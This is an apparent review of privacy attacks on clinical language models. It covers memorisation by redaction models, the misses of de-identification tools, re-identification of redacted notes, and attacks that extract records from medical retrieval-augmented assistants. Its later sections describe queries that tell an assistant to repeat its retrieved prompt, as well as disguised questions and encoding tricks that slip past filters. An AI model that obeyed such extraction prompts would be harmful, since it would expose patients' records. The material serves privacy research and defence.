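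The ranking could also overstate the leak. A dictionary of 80,000 surnames contains many rare ones, and NeuroNER might score a familiar surname above most of them without having been trained on that patient's record. To check for this, the researchers would have needed to rank the same surname with a model trained on other records. The model's scores for the original surnames did differ, on average, from its scores for surnames from outside the corpus, but the two sets overlapped heavily.

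The design of NeuroNER probably limited what it could memorise. It represents each word partly by a list of numbers learned from public text, and the researchers kept those numbers fixed during training, as the developers recommend. The private records could therefore change only the other parts of the model. Even when the researchers trained it on just 50 records to encourage memorisation, they found no leak.

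The two papers contradict each other less than they seem to. Seyedi and colleagues tried to recover patients' names, while Ali and colleagues tested locations, contact details and ID numbers. The NeuroNER attacks had to pick one name from a huge list, while the spaCy attack only had to do better than chance on average, so a model could easily resist the first kind of attack and still be vulnerable to the second.

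### Guessing names through AnonCAT

AnonCAT is a redaction model based on RoBERTa that University College London Hospitals uses to prepare records for research. Its developers fine-tuned it on 560 documents with identifiers marked by hand. In *Named Entity Inference Attacks on Clinical LLMs*, Sutton, Bai and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model reveal patients' names without a list of candidate names.

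AnonCAT cannot write names, so the researchers carried out a white-box attack using a second model that could. They removed the patient's name from a medical note and gave the rest to AnonCAT. They then trained the second model to write the missing name from AnonCAT's internal representation of the text, the numbers it computes before assigning labels.

The second model's first guess was right for about 2% of the 236 test examples, or about 5 of them. When the researchers allowed it up to ten guesses, the best result was roughly 8%, or about 19 examples. Several examples could come from the same note, so the number of different patients may be smaller.

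The researchers also tried a black-box version of the attack. They sent other notes to AnonCAT, trained a copy on the labels it returned, and attacked the copy. With five guesses per name, this worked almost as well.

The experiment by Sutton and colleagues could not have shown that the attack recovers names AnonCAT saw in training, although they present it that way. The missing names came from the i2b2 corpus of mostly American records, while AnonCAT had trained on notes from London. A correct guess therefore revealed a name from AnonCAT's training data only if the two collections happened to share it. The black-box result supports this reading, since the copy was almost as useful to the attacker even though it had never trained on the London notes.

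The second model had several other ways to get names right. The researchers trained it on 616 files of i2b2 notes with the names supplied and tested it on another 155. They assigned each file to one group without keeping a patient's files together. The 771 files came from at most 296 patients, an average of at least 2.6 each. If a patient had three files and one was in the test group, there was about a 96% chance ($1 - 0.2^2$) that at least one of the others was in the training group. If the corpus used the same invented name in all of a patient's files, the second model could have matched the patient's medical history to a name supplied in training.

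The second model could also have guessed common names. The researchers assumed that random guessing would succeed 0% of the time because so many names are possible. This is reasonable for blind guesses of letters or names, but the model had learned from 1,079 examples which names were frequent in this corpus. Notes also contain clues such as "Mr" that rule out many first names.

A proper baseline would have been the same attack on a RoBERTa model not trained for redaction. Diera, Lell and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization of Named Entities in Fine-tuned BERT Models*, show why this baseline matters. They fine-tuned BERT to classify emails and blog posts, made it generate text, and searched the output for names and other entities from the fine-tuning data. They found some, but BERT produced just as many before fine-tuning.

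The AnonCAT experiment shows only that someone with a collection of similar notes can train a model to guess a small share of the names missing from other notes. It does not show whether AnonCAT contributed to those guesses, and it provides no evidence that the names of London patients leaked. It also does not show that AnonCAT is safe, because nobody tried to recover names from the 560 documents. The hospital could test this by running the attack on those documents and on similar ones that it had left out of training, with no patient in both groups.

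### What differential privacy cost the redactor

Sutton and colleagues also trained three versions of AnonCAT with differential privacy. A number called epsilon sets the strength of the privacy guarantee, and smaller values give more privacy. The table shows how well each version found identifiers. Recall is the share of real identifiers the model finds, precision is another name for PPV, and F1 combines recall and precision.

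| Version of AnonCAT | Precision | Recall | F1 | Missed per 1,000 identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 0.965 | 0.989 | 0.976 | About 11 |
| Epsilon 8 | 0.760 | 0.781 | 0.769 | About 219 |
| Epsilon 2 | 0.760 | 0.784 | 0.770 | About 216 |
| Epsilon 0.1 | 0.636 | 0.699 | 0.653 | About 301 |

For a redaction model, this loss of accuracy is a privacy problem. Even the weakest guarantee caused AnonCAT to miss about twenty times as many identifiers. The hospital would protect the patients in 560 training documents but expose many more in the documents it redacted afterwards. Sutton and colleagues report that the UK's data protection regulator has suggested, in correspondence, that 95% accuracy would be acceptable for a redaction model used with other safeguards. A model that misses more than a fifth of identifiers would probably not meet that standard.

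The small training set may explain part of the loss. Seyedi and colleagues had warned that differential privacy would hurt accuracy most when data are limited, and might make a redactor release more sensitive information than it protected. Differential privacy also sharply reduced accuracy in a different medical task, assigning diagnosis codes to discharge summaries. The best method Dufour and Duncan (2025) tested in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* kept at most 63% of the performance of a model trained without differential privacy.

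The name-guessing attack did worse on the versions with differential privacy, but this is not evidence that the guarantee protected anyone's name. The guarantee covers only AnonCAT's training records, which did not include the names in the test. A likelier explanation is that the noise added during training made AnonCAT's internal representations less informative about any text, which would hinder both the attack and the redaction. The differences could also be partly chance, since they amount to a few names among 236 examples. The loss of accuracy is therefore much better established than the privacy benefit.

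### Leakage from generative redactors

In *PRvL*, Garza, Kotal and colleagues (2025) compared generative redactors built from several language models. They fine-tuned some models on pairs of original and redacted texts, and trained others to follow a written instruction with a few examples. They gave a third group similar examples through RAG, without further training.

The paper reports a "privacy leakage" score for each model, called SPriV, which is the number of identifying tokens the model failed to mask divided by the total number of tokens in its output. The score counts identifiers from the document the user has just submitted, which are context data, so it doesn't measure the kind of leak in the spaCy and NeuroNER experiments. A redactor could have a perfect score and still have memorised names from its training data.

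The best models scored 0.002. The score is a share of all the text, most of which was never private, so it is lower than the share of identifiers the model missed. In a 500-token redacted note, a score of 0.002 means that one identifying token remains. If the original had 25 identifying tokens, the model missed 4% of them. On English text from a different source, the scores of the four models tested rose to between 0.045 and 0.064.

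One of the worst results, for a small Llama model with RAG, is uncertain because the paper reports a score of 0.205 in its main results and 0.028 in a later comparison. The higher score would mean that a fifth of the output consisted of exposed identifiers.

Garza and colleagues trained and tested their PRvL models on synthetic text, so the models cannot reveal real patients' details from that training. This was a sensible precaution for models they intended to publish. But they did not try to extract the synthetic identifiers, and the models' scores do not show what a generative redactor trained on real notes would memorise.

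The RAG version could also leak identifiers from its store of examples. Each example is a sentence before and after redaction, and the software puts both versions into the prompt to show the model what to do. If a hospital filled the store with its own notes, the prompt for redacting Halloran's letter could include another patient's unredacted sentence, and the model might copy that patient's name into the output.

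## What slips past redaction, and can removed details be recovered?

A redaction model that leaks nothing from its own training data can still fail to protect the patients whose notes it redacts. It might miss Ingrid Halloran's name, leaving it readable to anyone who opens the shared file. It might mask her patient number, but an attacker could still recover the number from a model or document that contains it. Even if it masks everything it should, a neighbour might recognise her because the note describes a 64-year-old beekeeper. A more accurate redaction model would catch the missed name, but it wouldn't stop the neighbour from recognising her.

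### What Privacy Filter misses

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a redaction model that anyone can download and run on a laptop. OpenAI built it by retraining a text-generating model to label tokens. For each token, the model scores 33 labels: one for ordinary text and four for each of eight categories, which include names, addresses, phone numbers, dates and account numbers. The four labels show whether the token begins, continues or ends an identifier, or is a complete one. Software then chooses the most probable sequence of labels that fits together, so an identifier cannot end before it has begun. Users can adjust this step to mask more text, but it will then mask more harmless words too.

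The table shows some of the results that OpenAI (2026) published in the model's documentation. Recall here counts tokens, not whole identifiers.

| Text | Recall |
|---|---|
| Standard benchmark in six languages | 0.980 |
| Medical and legal questions, before fine-tuning | 0.795 |
| The same, after fine-tuning on a tenth of the training examples | 0.960 |
| Identifiers with unusual spacing | 0.631 |
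| Numbers with the digits written as words | 0.674 |
| Identifiers spelled out in the phonetic alphabet | 0.694 |

Each test used different examples, so the gap between 0.980 and 0.631 is not due only to spacing. The medical and legal questions contain unusual kinds of account numbers, which lowered recall, and OpenAI left dates out of that test. All of these texts are also synthetic, so the score of 0.795 is at best a rough guide to how the model would do on a hospital's notes.

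Privacy Filter also depends heavily on nearby words. In another of OpenAI's tests, it had a recall of 0.919 for phone numbers when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came just before the number. Recall fell to 0.574 when the phrase came after, and to 0.318 when there was no phrase. Clinical staff write in a hurry and may well leave such phrases out.

Tests on hospital notes found far more misses. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, ran Privacy Filter at its default settings on two collections with invented identifiers replacing the real ones. Privacy Filter found 33% of 889 identifiers in nursing notes and 29% of 29,023 in discharge summaries, although Burkin counted even partly masked identifiers as found. The Stanford/Penn de-identifier, a redaction model built for clinical text, found 96% and 74%.

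Much of this gap probably comes from what each tool counts as private. Privacy Filter has no category for organisations, and OpenAI trained it to mask only dates that identify a private person, whereas the usual US rules for medical notes cover nearly all dates. In *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026), an OpenAI detector, presumably Privacy Filter, found 97.4% of patients' names in hospital notes, 67.9% of patient numbers and only 12.6% of healthcare organisations' names. Burkin also developed a competing tool, so the comparison calls for some caution. Still, a hospital that relied on the default settings would release everything the model had left in.

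OpenAI recommends fine-tuning, testing on local documents and human review for medical work. Fine-tuning would probably help a lot, but if a hospital used its own marked-up notes, the redactor might memorise some of the identifiers in them.

Even a much better recall leaves many notes with something exposed. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) describes a clinical redaction tool with a recall of 0.88 on notes from Stanford Medicine, which contain an average of 7.4 identifiers each. That is about 0.9 missed identifiers per note. If every identifier had the same independent chance of a miss, the share of notes with no misses would be

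$$0.88^{7.4} \approx 0.39$$

With a recall of 0.98, the chance that a note has no identifiers left would be about 0.86, so one note in seven would still contain one. This assumes that misses are independent, but real misses tend to cluster, because a model that fails on an unusual surname may fail every time that name appears. More notes would then be clean than this estimate suggests, and the others would have several misses each. The harm also depends on what the model misses, since an admission date reveals much less than a full name.

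Published recall figures may also be too high, because the people who mark the test notes miss identifiers. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose language models on 100 notes from a children's cancer service. The models masked 414 details that the human annotators had not marked. An expert reviewed 49 of these and confirmed that all were PHI. Many of the identifiers that tools missed were local, such as the hospital's initials or the name of a building. When the researchers listed such types in the instructions, one model caught 48 of the 61 local identifiers it had previously missed. A redaction tool can therefore do well on another hospital's notes and still miss terms that local patients would recognise.

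### Screening a medical assistant's answers

A hospital can also place a redaction model between an assistant and its users to mask identifiers in each answer. This is harder than redacting notes, because an attacker who questions the assistant may be trying to fool the redaction model, whereas a doctor writing a note is not.

If the filter masks phone numbers written as digits, the attacker can try to make the assistant write them another way and then convert the answer back. Against this attack, the filter's score of 0.98 on a standard benchmark matters much less than its recall on the hardest format the assistant will produce. The attacker can also try several formats. If three formats each have an independent one-in-three chance of getting a number past the filter, at least one will succeed about 70% of the time.

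Developers can remove odd spacing and turn number words back into digits before they screen an answer. That should stop the formats they have thought of, but an attacker could invent a code. OpenAI tested Privacy Filter for a related weakness, using text that introduces a code word for an account number and gives the number much later. Privacy Filter missed the number more often when it was further from the code word.

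This kind of filter may not stop Halloran's nephew even if it never misses a name. Privacy Filter has no category for diagnoses, so if he asks about his aunt and the answer reads "[NAME] has acute porphyria", he still learns her diagnosis. In its announcement, OpenAI describes the model as one part of a larger privacy system and "not an anonymization tool".

### How a diffusion model fills in a gap

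A masked identifier may still exist elsewhere, for instance in the weights of a model trained on the original document. With most language models, an attacker who has the redacted copy uses the text before the gap as a prompt to try to recover the identifier. Diffusion language models, a newer design, can also use the text after the gap.

A diffusion language model learns by restoring hidden words. In training, software hides a random share $t$ of a passage's tokens, and the model predicts them from the tokens that remain visible. If $m_i$ is 1 for a hidden token and 0 for a visible one, training reduces the average of

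$$-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{L} m_i \log p(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens})$$

over many passages of length $L$ and many random choices of what to hide. BERT's training usually hid only a small share of the words, whereas a diffusion model practises with anything from a few missing words to a whole missing passage, so it can write complete documents.

An attacker can use this ability on a redacted document:

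1. The attacker puts mask tokens where the identifier used to be.
2. The model predicts all of the masked tokens from the text on both sides.
3. The software keeps the prediction the model is most confident about and leaves the others masked.
4. The model predicts the remaining tokens again, now with one more token to work from, until the gap is full.

The words after a gap can reveal a lot about what was removed. Many training documents might contain "call me on" before a phone number, but perhaps only one follows the number with "before the Skerra ferry leaves".

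### The infilling experiment

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (Wang and Asokan, May 2026) tested this attack on two open diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. Wang and Asokan fine-tuned each model on 10,000 Enron emails in five passes. The simulated attacker had a copy of the emails with the email addresses or phone numbers masked, and could query the model trained on the originals. Such a copy might come from a partial leak or a court-ordered release of the redacted documents.

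The table shows the share of masked details that each model restored exactly.

| Model | Email addresses, before fine-tuning | Email addresses, after | Phone numbers, before fine-tuning | Phone numbers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 1.4% | 40.5% | 0.3% | 28.9% |
| Dream-7B | 2.1% | 10.8% | 0.1% | 35.8% |

Before fine-tuning, the models could guess almost none of the phone numbers from the same surrounding text, so the results after fine-tuning are good evidence of memorisation. Near misses would add to the leak, because an attacker could try the few remaining possibilities by hand. LLaDA restored 41.3% of the phone numbers with at most two wrong tokens.

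Diffusion models do not appear to be more dangerous than ordinary ones, however. Wang and Asokan fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, which generates text from left to right, on the same emails. Given only the text before each gap, it restored 35.9% of the email addresses, compared with 16.3% for LLaDA. With a model like Llama 2, an attacker can still use the text after the gap by generating 16 candidates, inserting each one into the document and choosing the version to which the model assigns the highest probability. This raised Llama 2's result to about 50%, higher than LLaDA's 40.5%, so a redacted copy is useful to an attacker whichever kind of model the hospital has trained.

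The test favoured the attacker. Training made five passes through a small collection, which encourages memorisation. Each mask covered as many tokens as the missing detail and so revealed its length, which a placeholder such as "[PHONE]" would not. The researchers masked email addresses and phone numbers but apparently left people's names in place, and a name is a strong clue to an email address. They also did not test medical notes. In the earlier experiment on German discharge letters, fine-tuning added little to the models' ability to restore patients' names, although those models saw only the text before each name.

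An attacker with a redacted copy of Halloran's note would have a realistic chance of recovering her patient number if the hospital had trained a model repeatedly on the original. If the hospital had trained the model on the redacted copy instead, the attacker could not recover the number from it.

### Filling gaps from other documents

Attackers can also search other documents for redacted details, which doesn't require a model that has seen the original text. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, built a system that finds up to 100 documents related to a redacted text, selects the passages most relevant to each gap, and gives them to a language model that predicts the missing words.

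They tested it on 298 synthetic notes about 85 invented patients. With no other documents, the better of their two models restored 18% of the masked details exactly. A database of structured patient records barely helped, perhaps because the system could not make good use of that format. When the attacker had all the other notes unredacted, including those about the same patient, the model restored 42%. With the original note in the collection, it restored 91%, mostly by finding the note and copying from it.

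The middle result matters most for a hospital. Someone who has an unredacted referral letter about Halloran may be able to use it to recover details redacted from her discharge summary. An outsider with only general reference material would probably recover much less.

Filling some gaps may also fail to reveal whom a document is about. In a test on 127 European court cases, Charpentier and Lison had a second model rank all possible names. The right name was in the top ten for 28% of the redacted cases. After the system filled the gaps using every document except the original, that share rose only to between 29% and 37%, depending on the model. The system was better at restoring places and numbers than names.

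### What Safe Harbor requires

HIPAA lets hospitals de-identify records either by having an expert assess the risk or by following a fixed rule called Safe Harbor, which has two conditions.

The hospital must remove 18 types of identifier, including names, phone numbers, record numbers, photographs of faces, most dates and any location smaller than a state. The last type is a catch-all, "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code". Foley & Lardner's *Office of Civil Rights Releases Guidance on De-Identification of PHI* explains that the hospital must also remove these identifiers for the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that somebody could use the remaining information to identify the patient.

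Hospitals may keep years, ages under 90, and diagnoses in de-identified notes. Without the diagnosis, most notes would be useless for research. Once a hospital has met both conditions for de-identification, HIPAA no longer protects the data, according to TechTarget's *De-Identification of PHI According to the HIPAA Privacy Rule*. According to JD Supra's summary, the US health department acknowledges in its *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (HHS, 2012) that both de-identification methods leave some risk of identification even when hospitals apply them properly.

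Halloran's redacted note still gives her age, her beekeeping and her porphyria. None of these is a named item on the list, so the note could easily pass an automated check, though a careful reviewer might object. Mondaq's example of actual knowledge is a record that describes the patient as a former president of a state university. A redaction model that labels names and numbers cannot detect whether a hobby and a rare disease together identify one person.

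### Re-identifying notes from a New York hospital

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested how often an attacker could identify patients from notes redacted for Safe Harbor. They took 222,949 notes about 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a large hospital system in New York, and redacted them with Philter, a widely used tool. They then trained BERT to predict six facts from the redacted text: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient lived in a richer or poorer area, and the year and month of the note.

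The simulated attacker used these predictions to search a complete database of patients and picked one of the matching people at random. The chance of success is

$$P_{\text{reid}} = P_G \times \frac{1}{|\Omega|}$$

where $P_G$ is the chance that the real patient is in the matching group and $|\Omega|$ is the size of the group. A broad search is more likely to include the right patient but leaves more people to choose from, so the researchers tried many settings.

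At the attacker's best setting, the attack identified the right patient 0.34% of the time. Always guessing the most common value for each fact succeeded at most 0.0091% of the time, so the redacted text made the attacker about 37 times more likely to succeed.

Redaction removed surprisingly little of the information about where patients lived. The researchers predicted a patient's borough with an AUROC of 0.83 from the original notes, 0.78 from the redacted notes, and 0.59 from the diagnosis alone, which is a little better than guessing. Some of the remaining signal may have come from identifiers that Philter missed, since it found only about 91% of those in Burkin's nursing notes. But the diagnosis result suggests that even perfect redaction would have left some signal.

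Jiang and colleagues suggest that accepting a 0.34% risk would mean exposing more than 800,000 of the 278 million people who live in US cities. This calculation is wrong because in a larger population, more people would share the same six facts. The facts have only 5,760 possible combinations, so an average combination would fit about 48,000 of the 278 million people. Even with perfect predictions, an attacker who guessed each person's identity at random from the matching group would expect to identify at most 5,760 people in total.

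The 0.34% figure could also be too low for some patients. The attacker used only six broad facts and ignored unusual details in the notes, such as beekeeping. A person who read the matching notes and searched for those details online might do much better than picking one at random. The experiment measured the risk of an automated attack on everyone, so it is of little use for estimating the risk to a patient with a rare disease and an unusual hobby.

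### When the attacker already knows something

In *A False Sense of Privacy* (April 2025), Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues studied an attacker who knows three facts about a person and wants to learn the rest. For each person, they took three facts from the original record, reworded them, and used a search model to find the best-matching redacted record. One of their two datasets was MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions, most of which describe a patient.

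After Microsoft's Azure tool removed the PII, the attacker still found the right record 79% of the time, compared with 92% for unredacted records. The researchers also concluded that the attacker could learn 74% of the original information from the record it found, compared with 85% without redaction, so the tool made only a small difference.

These results are less alarming than they may seem. Exam questions rarely name the patient, so a tool that looks for names and addresses has little to remove. The three facts also came from the record itself, and the attacker searched a collection that was certain to contain that record. Facts from the end of a record, often laboratory results, led to the right record 82% of the time, compared with 62% for the age, sex and main complaint at the beginning. But few relatives would know a patient's laboratory results. Still, the study shows that someone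 who knows a few distinctive facts may not need a name to find a record.

More thorough redaction removes sensitive facts as well as identifiers. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) measures how well language models can do this. It breaks 514 texts, mostly emails from Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state, into 8,053 facts, including some that a reader would have to infer. Its 187 policies define what is sensitive, from teachers' names to business plans. After a model redacts a text under one of these policies, another model judges which facts a reader could still work out.

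Word masking removed 36% to 52% of the sensitive facts, depending on the model, and newer or larger models did little better than small ones. Rewriting the text removed more. The most thorough method, in which GPT-5 mini rewrote each text twice, removed 80.9% of the sensitive facts but preserved only 37.6% of the harmless ones.

RedacBench contains no patient notes, and many of its sensitive facts don't concern anyone's identity. The judge may also have memorized some of these famous emails during training, which would make redaction look worse than it was. Medical notes could still involve an even harder choice, because the fact that most needs protection is often the one researchers need. A hospital could delete the mention of Halloran's beekeeping without harming research, but a study of porphyria could not use her note without the diagnosis.

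### Do low success rates make redacted notes safe?

A hospital could reasonably argue that these experiments overstate the practical danger. The attack on the New York notes failed more than 99% of the time, even though the attacker had a complete patient database and training notes from the same hospital. Many research collections are open only to approved users who have signed an agreement. An attacker would also need outside information to identify anyone from a redacted note.

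This reply is convincing when the attackers are criminals who want records in bulk. They would need both the redacted collection and a matching list of patients, and even then most of their answers would be wrong and they could not tell which. Access controls also protect against the nephew, who probably recognises his aunt's details but cannot open a research database. But Safe Harbor does not provide those controls. HIPAA stops protecting the data once it is de-identified, so the hospital has to impose them by contract and rely on every recipient to follow the terms.

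The need for outside information protects patients less than it used to. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes AI agents that take an online profile without its direct identifiers, search the web and work out whose it is. The people in that test had public profiles to find, whereas many patients have never written about their illness online. Patients who have appeared in the news can be easier to identify. Palacios and colleagues cite earlier work that used news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records in Washington State hospital discharge data, which included the hospital, diagnosis and doctor but no names or addresses.

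The 43% from Washington describes people whose hospital stays had made the news, while the 0.34% from New York is an average over everyone, using six broad facts, so the two figures do not conflict. To judge whether Halloran's note is safe to share, a hospital should ask who will be able to read it and how many people fit its description. The UK data regulator uses a "motivated intruder" test, which Grötzner and Tippe describe in *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder* as a test of what a competent person could find out with the internet and public records. Such a person would probably fail to identify most patients in a restricted collection, but might need only one search to identify a beekeeper with porphyria whose local paper has written about her.

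## Can an attacker read out the records a medical assistant looks up?

A hospital that keeps its notes out of a model's training data can still expose them through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which copies relevant notes from a searchable store into the prompt. In tests on public medical dialogues, attackers have extracted hundreds of records with about 250 questions. But those attackers could search the whole store, which most users of a hospital's assistant should not be able to do.

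### From the store to the answer

A typical RAG system works in four steps:

1. The software splits the hospital's documents into records, computes an embedding for each one (the list of numbers that represents its meaning) and saves both.
2. When a question arrives, the software computes its embedding too and finds the few records whose embeddings are closest.
3. It puts the text of those records into the prompt, next to the question.
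4. The model writes an answer from the prompt.

An attacker has to succeed at steps 2 and 4. If the software never retrieves Halloran's note, the model has nothing to repeat, and if the model answers in general terms, the attacker does not see the note. Many attacks therefore use a message that combines text resembling the records the attacker wants with an instruction to repeat whatever the software has supplied.

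In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared six attacks and found that the two steps contribute almost independently. In one test on a collection of medical texts, an attack sent 200 questions to a system built on GPT-5.1. Records that had not come up before filled 49% of the record slots in the prompts, and the model repeated retrieved text for 84% of the questions. Multiplying the two rates gives 41%, close to the measured result of 43.8%.

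### A store of 1,000 records

Suppose a clinic's store holds 1,000 records and the software retrieves three for each question. If no record ever came up twice, 334 questions would retrieve the whole store. In practice, the same records keep coming up. If the software were equally likely to retrieve any record, the expected share retrieved after $n$ questions would be

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^n$$

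where $k$ is the number of records per question (3) and $N$ is the size of the store (1,000). If the model repeats the retrieved records for only a fraction $r$ of the questions, the share the attacker recovers is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{rk}{N}\right)^n$$

The last column of the table shows what happens if the attacker's questions are also so alike that they can reach only 200 of the records.

| Questions sent | Share of the store retrieved | Share recovered if the model repeats records half the time | The same, if the questions reach only 200 records |
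|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% | 14% | 11% |
| 250 | 53% | 31% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 78% | 20% |

An attacker who keeps asking about the same topic soon stops finding new records, so much of the research is about varying the questions. The share of records an attacker can retrieve also depends on the size of the store. If each question returns three records, 250 questions could retrieve at most 750, which is less than 0.4% of a store of 200,000.

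These shares matter most to someone who wants to copy the whole store. Halloran's nephew wants only one record, and a question that mentions her name, island and bees might retrieve it on the first try.

### The first medical demonstration

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, first demonstrated this kind of attack on medical text. Their store held 200,000 dialogues from HealthCareMagic, a public collection of patients' questions and online doctors' replies. The attacker sent 250 messages to each of three chat models, and the software retrieved two dialogues for each message.

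The attack retrieved 331 different dialogues when each message began with random text from the web, and 445 when each message asked about a particular disease. From those 445 dialogues, GPT-3.5 Turbo copied 195 different excerpts, while the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 copied 58. Of GPT-3.5 Turbo's excerpts, 148 concerned the disease the attacker had asked about.

A long instruction to repeat the text also reduced the number of different dialogues retrieved, because the software computes one embedding for the whole message and the instruction made the messages resemble each other. Retrieving more dialogues per question did not help the attacker much, because the models tended to copy only part of one dialogue.

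All three models are now old. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same attack on models available by the end of 2025, GPT-5.1 repeated retrieved medical text for all 200 questions and Gemini 3 Flash for 98% of them, but DeepSeek-V3 did so for less than 2%. The models that scored higher on a test of following instructions tended to leak more (a correlation of 0.58). A hospital that upgrades to a more capable model might therefore make its assistant easier to attack, unless the supplier has trained the model to refuse such requests.

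Zeng and colleagues also found that adding retrieved records to the prompt made the models much less likely to reproduce text memorised in training. A hospital that uses RAG instead of fine-tuning may therefore leak less data through the model's weights, but it then has to protect the store of records.

### Questions that look ordinary

A filter can easily recognise a request to repeat everything in the prompt. *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack called IKEA that instead asks questions a patient might ask, such as how doctors diagnose genetic disorders, and collects the answers.

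IKEA starts with the general topic of the stored records and a list of related keywords, and writes a question about one of them. If the assistant refuses or answers off topic, the attack avoids similar keywords. After a useful answer, it looks for a new keyword related to the answer but as different as possible from the last question. It continues in that direction until the answers become repetitive, then returns to the list.

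Wang and colleagues sent 256 questions to systems with 112,000 HealthCareMagic dialogues, and report that their attack, IKEA, "extracts over 91% of text chunks with a 96% success rate". The 91% is the share of record slots in the prompts that were filled by a new record. With four records per answer, as in some of their tests, that would be about 930 records, or less than 1% of the store. The 96% is the share of questions that the systems did not refuse to answer.

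A record also counted as extracted if the software retrieved it for a question that the model answered, even if the answer contained nothing from that record. The answers shared little wording with the records. In the HealthCareMagic tests, the overlap with the closest record averaged between 0.18 and 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with at least 0.95 for an attack that asked for exact copies.

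When Wang and colleagues gave the answers to another model as reference material, it correctly answered at least 92% of multiple-choice questions about the dialogues, compared with 44% when it had only the output of attacks that a filter had blocked. This is good evidence that a competitor could copy the medical knowledge in a store, but much weaker evidence about privacy, because an explanation of genetic disorders can be accurate without revealing anything about a patient.

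An ordinary question could still expose a patient if the store contains real notes. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of someone who asks a medical assistant about the side effects of radiation therapy and receives details of an identifiable patient, because the software retrieved that patient's file. The attacker would then have to separate these details from general medical knowledge. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry* describes a way to do this by comparing the assistant's answer with that of a language model that has no access to the store. In tests on a single subject area, the method was more than 90% accurate.

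### Choosing each question from the last answers

In *ALDEN*, Lyu, He and colleagues (2026) returned to messages that ask the model to reveal its prompt, but chose the topics more carefully. After each reply, their attack extracts keywords from the text it has recovered and groups them by meaning. It uses the group sizes to estimate roughly what the store contains and picks common topics, gradually giving less weight to those it has already covered. It also adds topics that are far apart in meaning. A small language model then writes a natural-sounding question to go with the instruction to reveal the prompt.

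The researchers built a store from 200,000 HealthCareMagic dialogues, set it to return three records per question, and sent 250 questions. ALDEN recovered 574 to 688 different records, depending on the model and the type of attack. An earlier automated attack, from *Pirates of the RAG* (2024), recovered 419 to 486 under the same conditions. When ALDEN targeted personal details, 62% to 92% of its questions revealed at least one. Each question took about 26 seconds, so all 250 would have taken less than two hours. Writing them with a commercial model would have cost about two cents.

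Counting repeats, ALDEN's total number of leaked records was between 1,099 and 1,714, but the software could have retrieved at most 750, three for each of 250 questions. Lyu and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. They may have counted several pieces of one record separately, in which case the number of different records could also be too high.

The researchers also give an example from what they call a real clinic's RAG system. The attacker posed as a 23-year-old who had had a root canal and whose dentist had since seen a dark area on a scan. The reply described another 23-year-old patient with a root canal and similar symptoms, and included a name, a city, a diagnosis and an insurer, which they masked before publication.

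This one reply is the only evidence from the clinic. Lyu and colleagues do not describe the system, say how many questions they sent, or report that the clinic confirmed the patient's existence. The patient in the reply matches the person in the question so closely that the model may have invented her. Someone would have to find her record among the clinic's records to rule this out.

The paper's other "real-world" tests use public data. One of the three models listed for them, Amazon's chronos-t5-large, reportedly leaked 549 different records, but it is designed to forecast series of numbers, so it is hard to see how it could have answered medical questions. ALDEN's results on simulated systems are plausible because other attacks have had similar results, but the paper does not establish that the attack worked on a real clinic's system.

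### Six attacks under the same conditions

Each of these papers used its own models, data store and definition of success, so their main results are hard to compare. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, ran six attacks on the same four collections: HealthCareMagic, the Enron emails, Harry Potter and Pokémon. They scored how well each attack got the system to retrieve stored text separately from how well it got the model to repeat that text.

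The table shows how many of the retrieved records were new, averaged over the four collections. With a similarity threshold, the software ignores any record that is not similar enough to the question, even if it is among the best matches.

| How the attack writes its questions | New records, no defence | New records, similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DGEA: strings of words aimed at unexplored parts of the store | 60.9% | 24.0% |
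| Strings of words aimed at random points | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| RAG-Thief: text that continues from records already recovered | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| IKEA: ordinary questions | 24.5% | 31.3% |
| Random words | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| Random sentences from a language model | 11.7% | 6.0% |

IKEA's score rose with the threshold because the software retrieved fewer records in total, so a larger share of them were new. The higher score does not mean that the attacker received more records.

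IKEA did much worse here than in the tests by Wang and colleagues, where its scores on five collections were mostly between 55% and 90%. It was also weaker in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. On their medical collection, less than 30% of the records it retrieved from the systems built on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were new. The three teams used different settings, and two independent results well below the original suggest that IKEA's success depends heavily on those settings.

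DGEA calculates which string of words will retrieve records from a part of the store it hasn't yet searched, and this works well only if the attacker uses the same embedding model as the hospital. When Qi and colleagues gave the attacker a different model, DGEA retrieved far fewer new records, while IKEA and RAG-Thief did about as well as before. An outsider who doesn't know which embedding model a hospital uses would probably do better with natural-language queries.

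Attackers also recovered more private information per retrieved token when Qi and colleagues converted each document into short facts, such as a person, a relationship and a disease, because the facts contained little else. Hospitals that convert notes into this form to improve searches may also make it more efficient for attackers to extract private information.

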